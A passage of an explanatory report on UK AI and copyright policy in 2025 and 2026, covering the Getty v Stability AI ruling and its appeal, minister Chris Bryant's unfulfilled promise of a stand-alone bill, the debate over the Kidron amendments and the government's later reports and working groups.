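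Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that, under the ruling, a company does not commit secondary infringement by importing a model it trained abroad, so long as the model does not store copies of the work. Bryant was therefore right that UK law applies to an imported model, but the ruling gives most copyright owners little protection. Importing a model that had memorised whole songs could still infringe. Lewis's point about the internet also stands, because a British user can question a chatbot on an American server, and it is doubtful whether the company imports anything by answering.

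The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Getty won permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton (2026) point out that the court will consider what "infringing copy" means, but not whether Stable Diffusion stores Getty's pictures. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* (2025) that if Getty wins on the meaning of the term, the judges will have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright.

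If Getty succeeds on both points, a model trained lawfully in another country could still infringe copyright when it is brought into Britain. Bryant's answer to Lewis would then look much stronger, but so would his warning that companies might keep their models out of the country. If Getty loses, copyright owners will need either evidence that a model has stored their work or a change in the law.

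Critics of the government said that owners could not enforce their rights over uses they could not see. One MP told Bryant in May 2025 that artists "should know when their works are being used". After the ruling, Getty complained that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, BusinessCloud reported, and urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules so that creators could avoid such costly cases.

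The critics were right that most creators cannot begin a case without this information. But Getty's main difficulty in Britain was proving where the training had happened, so a list of works alone would not have saved its training claim there. According to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*, Getty planned to use findings from the British case in its US lawsuit, including findings on the use of its pictures in American training. A rule that also made developers disclose where they trained their models could at least help copyright owners decide which country to sue in.

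### The government's position in 2026

In March 2026 the government agreed that greater transparency could help copyright owners assert their rights, but it did not propose a legal duty to disclose. It planned to monitor the rules in other countries and work on best practice with industry and other experts, including developers from abroad. A working group on transparency had met in late 2025, after Bryant left his posts. Its members generally agreed that disclosure should be useful in practice, but did not agree on how detailed it should be. The government also decided to leave the law on imported models as the High Court had interpreted it while the appeal went ahead.

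Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a law that would make developers disclose the copyright works they had used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to respond. On 27 August the government said it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. It had not ruled out a statutory duty, but any requirement would have to be "workable and proportionate". Bryant had raised much the same questions in Westminster Hall sixteen months earlier.

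## What did Bryant promise about a future bill, and what followed?

Bryant repeatedly told MPs in 2025 that Parliament would have to legislate on AI and copyright, and that one bill should cover the whole subject, but he never gave a date. By late November 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill.

### The wording of the promise

In the Data Bill debate of 12 February 2025, Bryant said that whatever the government chose to do, "I would have thought that it will look like a full, stand-alone Bill" (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2025). A few minutes later he was firmer, agreeing that "there will have to be legislation change" and adding that a single bill would be the better way to do it. He left the contents of that bill open.

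Bryant said the bill might include parts of what Baroness Kidron had proposed, or articles 18 and 20 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which he said the Conservative government had helped to draft and then left out of UK law. Article 18 entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer their rights. Article 20 lets them claim more if the original fee turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what the work has earned, unless a collective agreement already provides something similar.

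Both articles govern the contract between a creator and a publisher or record label, and neither is about AI. If a publisher licensed a novelist's book to an AI company for a large sum, the novelist could use article 20 to ask the publisher for more money. Neither article would help a novelist whose book an AI company had scraped without a licence. But the articles would have dealt with Bryant's worry that newspapers and labels might keep the licensing money.

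Bryant's remark about a stand-alone bill was a forecast, typical of a minister who does not control the parliamentary timetable. He made a similar one on 24 February, in a debate about children and social media, when he told MPs that "I am not allowed to make commitments on behalf of the Government", but that he would be amazed if they did not legislate further in that field (Hansard, *Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

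By June Bryant sounded more certain that a bill was needed, but he was no clearer about when it would come. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 3 June that he was "absolutely certain that we need to legislate in the round". When the Liberal Democrat MP Mike Martin asked for a timetable, Bryant answered "As soon as possible" and pointed out that he was not the Leader of the House, who manages government business there. On 10 June the Conservative MP Sir Julian Smith asked him to confirm that the government would provide "a timeline and a vehicle". Bryant replied, according to Hansard, "The right hon. Gentleman knows that I am not going to do that."

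Later in that speech, he said the process meant "introducing legislation" after ministers had studied the consultation responses, but by the end of the same sentence he was saying "then considering legislation". He may only have lost track of his sentence, but he made no firm commitment there.

### Kyle's bill and Labour's AI safety law

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, went further in a debate on 22 May, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He spoke of legislation that "I will propose as soon as I can" and said the country needed a "comprehensive set of legislative measures", but he too refused to name a date.

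Kyle also gave a different reason for legislating. He said existing copyright law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose", because AI companies had taken so much material while it was in force. He wanted a bill that would give creators modern digital rights and attract AI investment to Britain. But Bryant told MPs on 10 June that he wanted the copyright regime to be as robust as it had ever been. This left unclear whether the future bill would change copyright itself or add rules on disclosure and payment around it. James Frith asked that day what reform the government had in mind and what it would achieve that copyright did not already, but Bryant did not answer him in his closing speech.

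Labour had also promised a separate law on AI safety. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The two plans were easy to confuse with each other and with the Data Bill. Bryant complained on 10 June that The Guardian had called the Data Bill "the AI Bill". On 25 June an MP asked when ministers would bring forward legislative proposals on AI and then turned to licensing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records Bryant's reply that ministers would introduce proposals as soon as they had some.

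The safety law had not arrived by the autumn of 2026 either. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) reported that in October ministers tabled a clause for a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of legal powers to gain access to models among the gaps in UK regulation. Such security powers would not require a developer to tell a songwriter whether it had used her songs.

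### Bryant's case against the Kidron amendments

Peers kept rewriting the Kidron amendments, partly in response to the government's objections, so Bryant's arguments fit some versions better than others. The clauses that were in the bill in February required ministers to make detailed rules themselves. The version he opposed in June called for a draft bill instead.

In February Bryant objected to making significant changes to copyright through secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Parliament can accept or reject such rules but normally cannot amend them. He told Pete Wishart that these changes belonged in a bill, where MPs could examine them properly, and said he was surprised that Wishart wanted to give ministers so much power. Wishart replied that the clauses were at least in a bill that MPs were about to vote on, which made them "a security and a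 guarantee for our creative sector", while a better bill might never come.

Bryant had a good point about scrutiny, but he did not apply it consistently. On 4 March he asked the committee examining the same bill to approve powers for ministers to make regulations on smart data schemes, in which companies share a customer's data at the customer's request. He conceded that he was "not a big fan of secondary legislation", but he thought ministers needed such powers where technology was changing quickly, which was at least as true of AI.

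By June the objection was much weaker, because peers were now asking for primary legislation. Victoria Collins said on 10 June that the new amendment showed peers had understood the need for a separate bill.

The June amendment also weakened Bryant's argument that disclosure rules were useless without enforcement, because it said the draft bill "must make provision for enforcement". Bryant read those words out and asked who would decide whether the provision was good enough. He also thought that prescribing the bill's contents would pre-empt the consultation, whose responses were more varied than people assumed. Some questions had hardly come up in the debates, such as who, if anyone, should own the copyright in material made by AI.

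Bryant objected to the amendment on constitutional grounds, saying that no Parliament can bind its successor and that one session cannot bind the next. He said he knew of no bill in history that had required a future bill and specified what must be in it. Dame Caroline Dinenage told him he was "dancing on the head of a pin". She argued that all legislation binds those who come later to some extent, and that the amendment only called for the government to have a plan.

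Dinenage was closer to being right. The principle means that a later Parliament can repeal what an earlier one has passed, but an Act can still give ministers a duty that lasts until it is repealed. Bryant's own concessions did that by requiring ministers to report in the following months. Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 had also set a precedent by giving the government six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles and listing what it had to contain, including a public body with enforcement powers. That requirement also began with an amendment in the Lords.

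The same precedent also supports Bryant's argument that a draft bill would slow things down, because Parliament would examine the draft and then have to start again with the real bill. The government published its draft environment bill in December 2018, and the resulting Act did not become law until November 2021. Creators who wanted disclosure rules quickly had reason to worry about a similar wait, but Bryant gave no date for the bill he was offering them.

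Julian Smith said on 3 June that creators were desperate for a "hook" in the Data Bill and that working groups and ministerial promises did not reassure them. He said they would accept any method the government liked if it came with a deadline. Bryant said he understood, but that many people wrongly believed the bill weakened copyright, and that legislating on part of the issue would be a mistake. This did not meet Smith's request, because ministers could have met a deadline and still dealt with everything at once.

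Polly Billington, the Labour MP for East Thanet, suggested as a compromise that the Data Bill, which already committed the government to report on AI and copyright, could also give ministers the power to act on the findings. She cited the "Napster clause", which a Labour government had put into its Digital Economy Bill in 2010 to reassure the music industry that ministers could act if illegal downloading got out of hand.

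Bryant first answered that governments can always introduce legislation, and that Parliament should not create disclosure duties, and possibly a new offence, through "take it or leave it" regulations. Kyle had given Billington a related answer in May, saying that future technology secretaries might use such a power in very different ways.

Bryant then spent part of the weekend reading the 2010 debates. On 10 June he told MPs that the earlier government had published a white paper before legislating, that the Act had lost large parts of its text because of the general election, and that most of it was so controversial that the next government never implemented it. He was right that the precedent was not encouraging. The Act's reserve powers included one to make internet providers slow or suspend the connections of persistent infringers, which ministers never used. But the reserve power Billington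 wanted was meant partly as a warning to AI companies while the government worked on its bill, and Bryant's account of the 2010 Act did not address that.

Bryant also wanted to end the argument for practical reasons. The Data Bill contained measures that both main parties had supported at the election, and the dispute was about something the bill left out. The European Commission was waiting for a settled text, so delay could also endanger the EU's recognition of UK data protection law, which lets personal data move freely from the EU to Britain.

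### What the government conceded

The peers got the Data Act's reporting duties instead of the draft bill they wanted. Ministers strengthened those duties in June by cutting the deadline for the economic impact assessment and the report to nine months and adding the six-month progress statement. The report already had to cover transparency, technical solutions, access to data and licensing, and ministers extended it to enforcement and models trained abroad. They also promised working groups outside the Act.

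None of this required the government to legislate. Collins said of the new deadline, "Just three months". Dinenage welcomed the changes but thought they missed the point, and called the planned parliamentary working group "a distraction technique". Bryant reminded her that her own committee had asked for some of the items in the government's amendments.

The two working groups that Bryant announced on 12 February did not yet exist. On 25 February he corrected the record to say that the government "will be setting up" the groups, and removed the transparency group's start date. On 22 May Kyle announced a series of expert groups as though they were new. In June ministers added a separate group of MPs and peers as a sounding board. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs, complained that an email about the plan had gone to an unmonitored inbox late on a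 Friday night. She also warned against mixing policymaking with parliamentary scrutiny. Bryant apologised and offered to meet her. Kyle sent the committee chairs a letter about the group on the day the Data Bill became law (Kyle, 2025, *Letter from Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*).

Dinenage's deeper doubt was that the previous government had tried the same thing and the AI companies had walked away. Asked whether that might happen again, Bryant said "We will make sure that they engage." The two secretaries of state held three initial meetings with the creative, media and AI sectors that summer, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer by a junior technology minister (Narayan, 2025).

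### After Bryant left

Bryant and Kyle moved to the Department for Business and Trade in September 2025, so the two ministers who had spoken most about a future bill were no longer responsible for it. Ian Murray took over the creative industries brief, and Liz Kendall became technology secretary.

The new ministers kept to the Data Act's timetable, and on 15 December the government published its progress statement, UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials had analysed all the consultation responses individually, and ministers had met groups of MPs in October and peers in November. Four expert working groups now covered control and technical standards, transparency, licensing, and wider support for creatives. In January Murray told an MP who had asked about regulation that the priority was to get it right and "not legislate prematurely" (Murray,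 2026, in *Copyright*).

The report and impact assessment came out on 18 March 2026, the day they were due. In the accompanying statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), the government announced more work in four areas:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas;
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of how creators can control their works online, including best practice on input transparency;
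- a working group to consider whether government should help independent creators to license their work.

The review came closest to what Bryant had wanted to regulate, but it would examine "whether there is an appropriate role for government" in filling any gaps. A year after Bryant told MPs that the law would have to change, his successors were treating that as an open question again.

The government had no immediate plans for a bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 set out 37 bills for the coming session but did not mention further regulation of AI or copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, also noted that there was no stand-alone AI bill. On 15 May the government told a House of Lords committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according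 to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026).

Responsibilities changed again in July, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and gave the AI brief cabinet-level status for the first time, appointing Kanishka Narayan. The announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026). Narayan worked from the Cabinet Office, while Murray was now in the culture department, which had taken on digital policy. In a letter about AI regulation on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter covered safety and security but not copyright.

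On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Murray to ask which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. MPs had known whom to ask when Bryant held posts in both departments. She noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take. She also asked when it would launch the digital replicas consultation it had planned for the summer, and when it would publish the review of creators' control over their work. Ministers had cited that review in August when responding to Phelan's petition for a disclosure law. Dinenage asked for a reply by 30 October, but the government does not appear to have published one by early December.
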